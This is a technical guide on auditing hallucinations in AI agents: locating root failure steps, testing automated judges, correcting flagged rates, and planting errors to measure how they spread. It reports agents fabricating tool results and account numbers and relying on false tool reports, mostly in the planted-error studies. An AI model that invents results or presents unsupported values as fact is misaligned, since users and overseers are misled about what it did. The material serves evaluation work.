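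The invoice agent's note at step 3 would count, because the agent stated the number as a fact and then used it. When comparing agents, the evaluator should also report a rate that covers only visible actions and messages. Otherwise an agent that shows its reasoning would look worse than one that hides it.

### How to count an inherited error once

The label "resting on an earlier error" prevents double counting only if everyone applies it the same way. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and gives it the original error's type. A step that only restates the error counts as correct. Counting restatements as correct works for a chain of reasoning but not for a report to a user. If the invoice agent repeats the false account number in its final message, the user may save it and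 reuse it.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) takes a simpler approach and discards every step after the first incorrect one. This works for estimating the hallucination rate per step, but it would miss a separate later error, such as the false claim about a receipt.

An evaluator who wants a single score should penalize related errors only once. Zhou, He and colleagues group claims that come from the same mistake and deduct points only for the most serious consequence.

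### When part of the trace is missing

Outside evaluators often can't see everything an agent did. Grok's website doesn't show its plans, so Zhan and colleagues could not calculate its intent or propagation scores. A hidden search result is a more serious problem, because a claim the agent took from it will look invented.

When some of a run's results are hidden, an auditor should add a "can't tell" label and report the rate of unsupported claims as a range. Suppose an agent makes 500 claims. The visible evidence shows that 20 are unsupported, but another 40 may depend on hidden results. The rate is then between 4% and 12%. Dropping the 40 claims would give a single figure of 4.3%, but this assumes that they are unsupported as often as the rest.

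For its own agents, a company can avoid the problem by recording the trace itself. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and captures its messages, tool calls, outputs and files. It links these records in a graph, so a reviewer can go from a claim to the evidence behind it without reading the whole log.

### What an audit costs

Human review is the main expense. Reviewing Zhan and colleagues' 20 traces took 25 to 50 hours per pass, or 10 to 20 seconds per unit. Seven experts each spent over 300 hours on Wang, Feng and colleagues' traces, or at least 45 minutes per trace, even though language models had already suggested where the errors were.

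Short business tasks take less time to audit. One person can audit 200 invoice runs in about 11 hours if each run has 10 units and each unit takes 20 seconds. Tracing an unfamiliar value to its source will take longer than 20 seconds, so it makes sense to time a few runs before setting a budget.

The evaluator can reduce the cost further by using the cheapest suitable check for each unit. A program can look for account numbers, names and amounts in earlier observations. A small model can settle the easy claims. In a test of Zhan and colleagues' pipeline, a small model handled about 40% of claims without lowering overall accuracy. A larger model can label the rest, once the evaluator has measured how well it labels claims.

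People should then check every unit that could cause irreversible harm and a random sample of the others. The sample must include units that the automatic checks passed. If Shan, Huo and colleagues had reviewed only the calls that their program flagged, they would have found its 64 false alarms but none of its 390 misses.

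## Finding the first faulty step and testing automated judges

An audit lists a run's original errors, but a developer also needs to know which of them made the result wrong. Both tasks take people a long time, so most evaluators will want an automated judge to do some of the work. But judges often identify the wrong step, and even a fairly accurate judge can flag several times as many runs as contain a hallucination.

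### Correcting a step and rerunning the rest

To find the root step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the final result right, an evaluator can test a suspect step directly:

1. Restore the conversation, files and databases to their state just before the suspect claim or action.
2. Replace it with a correct one.
3. Let the agent continue from there, and score the final result.
4. Do the same for any earlier suspects. The earliest one whose correction gives the right result is the root step.

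In the invoice run, the evaluator would replace the note at step 3 with "The lookup returned no account number." If the agent then pays nobody and asks the user for the details, the correction has worked.

Liu and colleagues write the set of steps that pass this test as H = {t : y ≠ y* and y(t) = y*}, where y is the original result, y* is the right one, and y(t) is the result after correcting step t. The root step is the smallest t in H. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) automates the corrections by generating a small edit to a suspect step and checking that it turns the failed run into a success.

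### Random reruns and shared causes

A single rerun is weak evidence because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose the invoice agent invents a number in 40% of runs where the bank field is empty. If the evaluator reruns the task from step 1 without correcting anything, the result will be correct 60% of the time, and in those cases step 1, opening the invoice, will look like the root step.

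Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this problem and a way around it. The evaluator redraws each step many times, along with everything after it, and picks the latest step where redrawing still clearly improves the outcome. Here are invented figures for the invoice run:

| Redrawn from | Right results in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Step 1, opening the invoice | 60 |
| Step 2, finding the order | 60 |
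| Step 3, note on the bank details | 60 |
| Step 4, searching the ledger | 2 |
| Step 5, setting up the payee | 2 |

The note at step 3 is the last point where a new attempt can save the run. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes, where it found the right step.

Redrawing fails if the agent invents a number every time, since every row would then be close to 0, but correcting the note would still work. The safest test is to rerun the task about 20 times with the corrected note and 20 times with the original. If 19 of the corrected runs succeed and only 1 of the original runs does, the note caused the failure.

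Some failures have no single root step. Suppose the task covers two invoices and the agent invents an account number for each. Correcting one number will usually leave the other wrong, so neither correction alone would prevent the failure. Other failures occur only when two errors combine, such as an invented number and a false claim that the supplier confirmed it. Correcting either error would prevent the failure, but only the earlier one counts as the root step under the definition.

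Shah divides responsibility among the steps in such cases using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. In an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, those steps had values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step had a value of about 0. Calculating these values takes many reruns, so for most audits it is enough to record "no single root step" and list the original errors.

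*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common shared causes are. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, with about 331 restarts per run, and estimated its chance of success from each point. In 17 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the agent's chances fell over several steps. In simulations based on these runs, even the full method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

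Shen and colleagues also had four OpenAI models read the traces and name the first mistake. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps the models named (66%), and only 7 of their answers matched the step with the largest drop. Shen and colleagues conclude that such labels rarely identify the cause of a failure.

The labelled steps may still have contained mistakes. The method measures each step against the agent's usual behaviour, so an error the agent nearly always makes causes no drop. Most of the comparisons also used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, too few to detect a small drop reliably. A human annotator's labels had the same problem at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The results are a good reason to confirm a root step with reruns before spending money on a repair, but not to discard an audit's list of unsupported claims.

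### How well judges find the step by reading

Reruns are expensive, so most researchers have people or models read the trace instead. AgentHallu, the main test of this approach for hallucinations, has 693 traces averaging 7.6 steps. Liu and colleagues' annotators initially agreed on the root step 77.9% of the time, then settled their differences by discussion. The table shows how often, in percent, each of five proprietary models named the same step as the final human label.

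| Judge | All hallucinations | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 64.4 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3 | 54.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0 | 53.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 57.6 | 4.9 |
| Average | 35.7 | 54.9 | 11.6 |
| Random guessing | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

For an agent that handles payments, the tool-use results matter most, and two of the judges did worse than random guessing on those tasks. They may struggle to keep track of what each tool call changed. Unclear labels probably aren't the cause, since the annotators agreed most often on tool-use tasks (85.4%). For simple cases like the invented account number, a program that searches for the number's first appearance would do better than any of these models.

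Accuracy also fell as traces got longer. GPT-5 found the root step in 40.3% of traces with up to five steps but 23.9% of those with 11 or more. A judge has more steps to choose from in a longer trace, which explains part of the fall.

These scores are lower than they would be on ordinary traces. Before the annotators started, Liu and colleagues had four models label each trace and removed those on which all four agreed. All four were also among the judges they later tested. Suppose this removed half of the hallucinated traces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of them. Its accuracy on the full set would be about 66% instead of 41%. (Liu and colleagues don't report the real figures.)

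GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the worked solutions that guided the annotators. This may have biased the labels towards those models' judgements, which may also have raised some scores.

### Results with newer judges

The judges in AgentHallu date from 2025. Researchers have since tested newer ones, mostly on failures in general, not just hallucinations. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the most widely used test, Who&When, a set of failed runs by multi-agent systems. According to Shah, the best method at the time found the faulty step in only about 14% of runs.

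*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried five newer models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) added GPT-6 Astra. Two other tests use longer runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had people mark the first mistake in coding and computer-use runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which the root step came a median of 48 steps before the end.

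| Test | Judges | Length of traces | First faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs (Zheng and colleagues) | Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 9 steps on average | 43–52% |
| Who&When, short runs (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 9 steps on average | 45–50% |
| Who&When, long runs (Zheng and colleagues) | Same five models | 29 steps on average | 25–39% |
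| Traverse (Rahman and colleagues) | Best of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 steps on average | 27% (coding), 32% (computer use) |
| LongRCA Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Often over 100 steps | 13%, or 24% with a method that organizes the evidence |

Judges have clearly improved on short runs, but they still miss the faulty step about half the time, and more often on long runs. The differences between models mean little, because the percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. With so few long runs, one extra correct answer adds 3.6 points. The LongRCA result comes from a cheaper model, so the strongest judges could probably do better.

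A better prompt may not help much. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the way they asked their judges rarely helped. GPT-5 did improve on AgentHallu when it read the traces one step at a time, with accuracy rising from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Training looks more promising. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels, located mistakes better than the much larger judges in their test.

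Judges also differ in how readily they flag a mistake. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged a mistake in 46 of the 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of the 10 successful ones. OpenAI's older o3 flagged only 3 of the successful runs but flagged nothing in 13 of the failed ones. Most of the flags on successful runs were probably false, because a human annotator found a mistake in only 1 of the 10.

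### What planted errors can show

Even careful annotators disagree about where a natural error began. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error, because they then know where it is. For HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues had language models alter one turn of a real agent trace, for example by changing the ID that the agent read from a database, and then adjust the later turns to fit.

The 14 judges tested included some from AgentHallu's test, such as GPT-5 mini, and some newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none as recent as GPT-6. Half of the traces contained an error, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 scored highest in English, with 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in Chinese, with 64.6%. Most judges scored between 45% and 53% in Chinese, so they could barely tell altered traces from clean ones.

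HaluCheck's root-step scores, at up to 76.2% in English and 68.1% in Chinese, are much higher than AgentHallu's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. HaluCheck counts only hallucinated traces that the judge had already flagged, while AgentHallu counts all hallucinated traces. If a judge flags 80 of 100 hallucinated traces and names the right step in 61, it scores 76% by HaluCheck's method and 61% by AgentHallu's. A judge can also score well by HaluCheck's method while being poor at detecting hallucinations. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best root-step score in Chinese, but its detection accuracy was only 46.1%.

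Some of the planted errors may not be errors. When people checked a sample of 100 traces in each language, they confirmed 92.2% of the alterations in English but only 84.1% in Chinese. A judge that correctly passed a harmless alteration would lose credit.

It is also unclear how well these scores predict performance on natural errors. Qiu and colleagues ran the same 14 judges on AgentHallu. Judges that caught more planted errors also caught more natural ones (a correlation of 0.87), but overall accuracy on the two tests was almost unrelated (0.17). Overall accuracy also depends on false alarms, so a judge's record on planted errors is a poor guide to how well it balances catching errors with avoiding false alarms. Training two small models on planted errors improved their scores on HaluCheck but lowered them on an outside test of agents.

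Planted errors can also leave clues that natural ones don't. Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for using them:

- The error matches a documented kind of failure.
- No simple rule can find it from the way the researchers made it.
- Altered and clean traces otherwise look alike.
- The labels don't depend on any of the judges under test.
- People confirm that the error is real.

Their own first set of planted errors failed because a simple rule could find every altered link between steps. A second set avoided that clue, but they could not show that it met all five conditions, so they gave neither set any weight in their results.

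Planted errors are useful for rejecting weak judges and checking that a new version of a judge hasn't got worse. To estimate how many real hallucinations a judge will catch, an evaluator needs to test it on real ones from the company's own agent.

### Testing a judge on one's own runs

For most risk estimates, the judge only has to decide whether a run contains a hallucination, which is easier than finding the root step. The evaluator should test the two abilities separately.

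1. **Collect natural examples.** If only 1.5% of ordinary runs contain a hallucination, 200 random runs will include about three. The evaluator can add hallucinated runs from tests that provoke fabrication, though these may be easier to spot than ordinary ones. Clean runs should come from ordinary work.
2. **Have two people label each run** by the evidence-based definition, without seeing the judge's verdict. They should settle disagreements before anyone compares the labels with the judge's.
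3. **Calculate sensitivity and specificity.** Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it passes.
4. **Calculate κ**, which measures agreement beyond chance.
5. **Compare the judge with a trivial rule.** In AgentHallu, 64% of traces contain a hallucination, so a judge that flagged everything would be right 64% of the time. GPT-5 managed 70.6%. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of traces from AI scientists, always blaming the first step would be right for 68.1% of the traces with errors.
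6. **Change the wording.** The evaluator should run the judge several times with the same prompt, then with reworded ones. "Find the mistake" implies that there is one, so it may produce more flags than "Decide whether there is a mistake".
7. **Try a judge from another model family**, different from both the agent's model and the first judge.

Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times on 19 of 20 traces, compared with 5 of 20 for o3, yet it was one of the judges that flagged most of the successful runs. Agreement between related models is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a second judge from the same family may repeat the first one's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on 52 of 57 runs, while GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21.

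Suppose a sample has 60 hallucinated runs and 200 clean ones, and the judge flags 42 of the hallucinated runs and 10 of the clean ones. The judge's sensitivity is 42/60, or 0.70, and its specificity is 190/200, or 0.95. κ is 0.68, which many evaluators would accept.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The company then runs this judge on 10,000 ordinary runs, and it flags 600 of them, or 6%. To find the true rate, let π be the share of runs that contain a hallucination. The judge flags some hallucinated runs correctly and some clean runs by mistake, so:

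flagged rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives:

flagged rate = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease rates from imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. For the invoice agent:

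π = (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.65 = 1.5%

The true rate is about a quarter of the flagged rate. The expected counts show why:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated runs | 108 | 46 | 154 |
| Clean runs | 492 | 9,354 | 9,846 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Roughly four flags in five are false, because clean runs are so common that the 5% the judge wrongly flags outnumber all the hallucinated runs. The judge is right on 94.6% of these runs, but κ has fallen from 0.68 to 0.27 solely because a smaller share of them are hallucinated. A κ measured on a test set with many hallucinations therefore doesn't apply to ordinary work.

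#### When the correction fails

At low rates, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the same 6% would mean a true rate of 4.5%. At 0.94 the estimate would be 0, and below that it would be negative, a flaw that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes in medical testing. With 190 correct verdicts on 200 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is about 0.91 to 0.97. Given that uncertainty alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 5%.

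Errors in sensitivity matter less here. With 42 of 60 hallucinated runs flagged, the interval for sensitivity is about 0.57 to 0.80, and the estimate varies only from 1.3% to 1.9% across it. An evaluator who expects a low rate should therefore use more of the labelling budget on clean runs.

The formula also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the denominator is close to 0, so small errors in the inputs greatly change the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

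When an automated judge flags no errors, the result is reassuring only if the judge is known to catch the relevant errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the problems in live transaction agents. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing, so the true rate of problems was unknown without human labels.

The correction requires all figures to use the same unit, either claims or whole runs. A judge that passes 99% of clean claims will pass only about 90% of clean runs with ten claims each, if its mistakes are independent. Using 0.99 as the specificity for whole runs would make the corrected rate far too high.

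Finally, the correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the sample as in live use. A new version of the agent may hallucinate more subtly, which would lower the judge's sensitivity without anyone noticing. The evaluator should label a fresh sample whenever the agent, the judge or the kind of task changes.

The confidence interval should account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as the number of runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to compare reviews of scientific papers, gives a practical method. Its judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers redrew the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

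When hallucinations are rare, having people check every flag is often better than relying on the formula. For the invoice agent, that means reviewing 600 runs instead of 10,000, and it removes the 492 false alarms. The reviewers should also audit a random sample of the 9,400 unflagged runs, since about one in 200 of those contains a hallucination the judge missed.

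## Planting errors to measure how far they spread

An audit of natural errors gives a rough measure of propagation, but it can't show how a run would have ended without the error. To find that out, an evaluator can run the same task twice, once normally and once with a known error planted at a chosen step, and compare the results.

### The paired experiment

Suppose an evaluator has the agent handle each of 200 invoices twice. In the second run, the evaluator changes one digit of the account number that the bank lookup returns. Each invoice also lists the correct number, so a careful agent could notice the difference.

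| | Planted run right | Planted run wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run right | 72 | 108 | 180 |
| Normal run wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

The table gives two measures of spread. The risk difference is the error rate with the planted error minus the error rate without it:

124/200 − 20/200 = 62% − 10% = 52 percentage points

The other measure is the share of previously correct runs that become wrong, which is 108/180, or 60%. It shows how likely the planted error is to make a run fail when it would otherwise have succeeded, whereas the risk difference covers all tasks, including those the agent would have failed anyway.

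An evaluator can't get either number from observed failures, because an early error and a later failure often have the same cause. If an invoice has no bank details, the agent is more likely to invent an account number, but it also can't pay the supplier whether or not it invents one. Runs with an invented account number would therefore fail more often even if the invention caused none of the failures. In the paired experiment, the evaluator decides which runs get the error, so difficult tasks are equally common in runs with and without it.

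### One wrong argument in the first tool call

Gurram (2026) ran this experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In the planted run, the harness replaced one argument of the agent's first tool call with a wrong value in the correct format, such as a different city. Seven models produced 1,085 pairs of runs.

A validator scored the runs. The simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, so the program knows what a correct call would have returned. It makes four checks:

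- whether the agent called the right tools
- whether those calls ran with the right arguments
- whether the data ended up in the right state
- whether the correct tool results support the values in the agent's answer

The planted argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Of the 516 runs that were correct without it, 286 (55%) became wrong.

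The effect was larger in the 376 pairs where the planted run made at least one tool call and none of its calls failed a format check. In these pairs, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%, and 186 of 277 correct runs (67%) became wrong. But these pairs were selected by what happened after the harness planted the error, which can bias the comparison. Their tasks were also easier, judging by the lower error rate without a planted error.

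The validator recorded how each of the 286 runs went wrong:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never repeated the call with the right argument | 157 |
| Left the task incomplete | 48 |
| Refused | 39 |
| Fabricated a result | 27 |
| Gave wrong values in the answer | 9 |
| Made calls in an invalid format | 6 |

It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly, but not all of the other runs ended in a false statement. The 39 refusals may have been honest, and 22 of the 157 runs in the first row gave answers that passed the fourth check. Those 22 count as wrong only because the planted argument fails the second check.

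Chance also explains some of the changes. In 47 pairs, the run was wrong without the planted error and right with it. A wrong argument is unlikely to help, so these reversals are mostly random variation, and probably at least as many correct runs became wrong by chance. Subtracting 47 from the 286 would lower the share from 55% to about 46%. The risk difference already subtracts these reversals.

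In 152 of the 157 runs in the first row, the model wrote the correct argument and the harness then changed it. The experiment therefore measures how well agents notice that a tool has returned a result for the wrong argument. An agent may respond differently to an error in its own notes, so an evaluator who wants to know how an invented account number spreads should plant it there.

### How the scorer changed the result

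Gurram also scored the same pairs with language-model judges and with string matching, which checks whether the agent's answer contains words from a reference text. The table gives error rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Scorer | Normal runs | Planted runs | Difference | Difference where the calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4 | 74.5 | +22.0 | +44.7 |
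| Three judges combined | 67.2 | 69.7 | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | 51.4 | 56.0 | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| String matching | 35.0 | 31.8 | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The combined judges measured an effect only about a ninth as large as the validator's, with a confidence interval that included zero. They had already marked two-thirds of the normal runs as wrong, which left few runs that could change from right to wrong. Part of the reason was that the references described each task without giving its answer. Under string matching, the planted error even appeared to help, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain most of the reference's words.

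The validator and string matching also gave different scores for the models' performance. On 306 normal runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by string matching but 5.6% by the validator. It ran no tools in 94% of those runs, yet its answers mentioned the right city or event.

People also had trouble labelling these runs. Three annotators labelled 100 runs, and the validator's result differed from their majority label on 18. The correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of those cases, and the other two were unresolved.

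This is strong evidence for checking answers against tool results, but it is not strong evidence against all model judges. These judges compared answers with vague references, and judging is much easier with the full trace and the correct tool results. A validator also needs correct specifications. Gurram found that the stored answer key contradicted the user's request in 38% of the tasks the validator could check.

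### Agents that look robust because they never call a tool

In five of the seven models, the planted argument raised the error rate by 25 to 36 points. It had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini (2.9 points) or Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.6 points), but neither model was good at catching errors. Gemini ran no tool in 165 of its 175 planted runs, so there was usually no tool call to corrupt. GPT-4o-mini ran no tool in 95 of 175, and many of its other runs included calls in an invalid format.

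If a wrong argument ruins 70% of the runs it reaches, an agent that calls its tools in 95 of 100 runs could lose up to 67 runs, while one that calls them in only 10 could lose at most 7 and would look nearly ten times as robust. An evaluator should therefore report how many planted errors reached the agent, along with the agent's error rate on normal runs. Gemini was wrong in 95% of its normal runs, so it had almost no correct runs to lose.

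Gemini 2.0 Flash often invented results for tool calls it never made. A simple rule counted a run as fabricated if the agent got no tool output but reported a result that could only have come from a tool. Across 13 models, the fabrication rate in runs set up for a planted error ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini at 38.5%. These rates are probably underestimates, since the rule missed about a third of the cases that a GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged.

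The harness caused much of this fabrication. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and gave priority to the final answer. The run then ended without executing the tool, and the user received the model's guess at the tool's output. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model ran no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

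The models still wrote the false results, so these are hallucinations, but the rates are specific to each model in this harness. Gurram suggests making the model stop after each tool call, or rejecting any final answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run.

### Withdrawn claims and remaining limits

The first version of Gurram's paper appeared in April 2026, and the results above come from a November revision that withdrew several claims. The most important was that a wrong argument had about a 0.62 probability of spreading. Gurram had split propagation into stages, but the score for the middle stage already required a wrong final answer, so the calculated chance of moving from that stage to a wrong answer was always 100%. In most cases where agents seemed to reject bad arguments, they had not called tools.

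Gurram also withdrew a claim that a lightweight monitoring program reduced hallucinations in every model that called tools. The program lowered the number of wrong answers mainly by stopping the agent from answering. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers and cut wrong ones from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks, but withholding the same number at random would have cut them to 37.1%. The program also couldn't detect the planted arguments, because the tool calls containing them ran normally.

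The revised results have limits of their own:

- The tools are simple simulations. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models, fabrication rates were similar with simulated and real tools (13.8% and 11.6%), but the pilot used different tasks and planted no errors.
- The harness didn't show models which arguments each tool accepts. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.
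- The seven models are old, and one of them, o3-mini, supplied only 35 pairs.
- Gurram planted only one kind of error, always in the first call, and ran each side of a pair once.
- Gurram was the sole author and developed the validator while looking at some of the data it later scored.

The 22-point effect is therefore a poor predictor of the effect in a current agent. The study is most useful for its method and its evidence that a bad scorer can miss a large effect.

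### Whether the agent had a chance to notice

A planted error can spread because the agent ignored evidence against it or because the agent never saw any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in 1,191 runs of newer models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. It planted an error only in tasks the same agent had already solved without one, and only where the agent could have found contrary evidence in time.

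One of the four planted errors blocked a change to a flight reservation, but the tool still reported success. An agent could discover the failure by opening the reservation again. The table covers the first run of each case.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
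| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Overall, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. But under the evidence-based definition, only 17 of those runs involved a hallucination at that point. In the other 84, the agent believed a faulty tool and had seen nothing to contradict it.

Whether a model checked the reservation explained most of the difference in how often models relied on the false report. GPT-5.6 Luna reopened the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reopened it and relied on the report in all 30. Checking also depended on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, reliance on the report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

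Agents did not always catch an error when they had the evidence to do so. Another planted error moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, yet the agents relied on the false one in all 149 runs.

### How errors spread through several agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. One might read an invoice, another check it and a third approve the payment. Testing every possible error in every arrangement of agents would take too many runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a model meant to predict how far errors spread through the whole system, using measurements of each agent.

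First, they run each task with and without a planted error. A language model, the observer, compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. From many such pairs, they fit two matrices for each agent v:

input difference = A_v × (planted difference and differences in earlier agents' outputs)

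output difference = M_v × input difference

The matrix A_v describes how errors from different places combine in what the agent reads. The matrix M_v describes how much of each kind of error the agent passes on, and whether one kind turns into another. REPA predicts the result for the whole system by starting with the planted difference and applying each agent's matrices in order.

In an invented example with one kind of error, an invoice reader passes on 90% of the error it receives, a checker 40% and an approver 80%. The approver reads messages from both the invoice reader and the checker and gives them equal weight.

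| Agent | Input difference | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1.00 (planted) | 0.90 |
| Checker | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Approver | (0.90 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.63 | 0.50 |

About half of the planted error reaches the final answer. If the approver read only the checker's message, the figure would be 0.36 × 0.8, or 0.29.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six arrangements, such as a chain, a debate and a vote. They compared it with direct regression, which predicts the final difference straight from the planted one. For ranking test conditions by how far errors spread, REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, against 0.47 for direct regression. (A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match in order.)

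Some of this advantage may come from knowing where the error was. The direct regression used one formula for every location in an arrangement, but location mattered a lot. Giving the same false information to every agent that read the task lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, compared with 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

#### Why a good ranking doesn't give good magnitudes

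REPA was barely better than direct regression at predicting the size of the differences, with an average error of 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.25. Rank correlation depends only on order, so predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% would get a perfect score even if the true figures were 30%, 60% and 90%. The correlation also uses averages over many questions, which smooth out random variation, while the average error includes the misses on single questions.

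The gap between order and size is clearest in ErrPropBench-10, a 1,500-question test that Yu and colleagues built from seven subjects and three existing question sets. The average rank correlation across the ten sets was 0.81.

| Question set | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Photosynthesis | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Average of all ten | 0.81 | 0.29 |

An evaluator could use REPA to decide which of several arrangements to test first or where to add a check. They couldn't use it to estimate how many payments will go wrong, because even perfect predictions would be of changes in content, not the chance of failure.

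The measurements are also uncertain. The observer's judgments about hallucination agreed only moderately with those of stronger models (0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement), and that check used a different scoring method from the prediction experiments. In the prediction experiments, the observer's instructions included information about the planted error, which it was told to ignore. The tests covered question answering with fixed arrangements, so REPA still needs testing on agents that use tools.

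### Where to plant an error, and what kind

The best place for a planted error is a value that could do irreversible harm, at the step where the agent would naturally get it wrong. For the invoice agent, that is the account number at step 3. Testing a second location closer to the payment shows whether the agent has less chance to recover from a late error. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted each error a quarter of the way through the run, a rule that works for runs of different lengths.

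The error should be plausible and in the correct format, since a value the tool rejects can't spread. The evaluator can put the error in one of three places:

| What the evaluator changes | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The agent's note, to a number no tool returned | Whether the agent goes back and corrects its own false belief |
| The tool's result, by one digit | Whether the agent compares it with other evidence |
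| The argument the tool executes | Whether the agent notices that the result answers a different request |

It is best to start with one error per run. When Zheng and colleagues combined faults in ToolRobustBench, the results didn't follow from those for each fault alone. Later tests can use errors that have already spread. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) has separate levels for an error from the previous round and for several errors that have affected later rounds.

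The procedure is then:

1. Run the agent normally and save the state just after the step where the error will go. Starting both runs of a pair from this point ensures that the agent has already made the tool call.
2. Write down which observation would contradict the error, and check that the agent can reach it before the harmful action.
3. Plant the error, and confirm from the log that the agent received it.
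4. Continue a second run from the same saved state with nothing changed, as a control.
5. Score all the runs with a validator if possible. If people or models do the scoring, don't tell them which runs contain the error.

The control in step 4 comes from *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which tested whether a model could rescue a failed run by replacing one action. The study also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same point and subtracted its success rate, so that chance successes weren't credited to the replacement. If 9 of the invoice agent's 180 correct runs (5%) go wrong when the evaluator reruns them unchanged, the planted error accounts for about 55 of the 60 percentage points.

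### How many pairs to run

The precision of the risk difference depends mainly on the pairs whose two runs have different results. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number that are wrong only with the planted error, and c the number that are wrong only without it. The approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n
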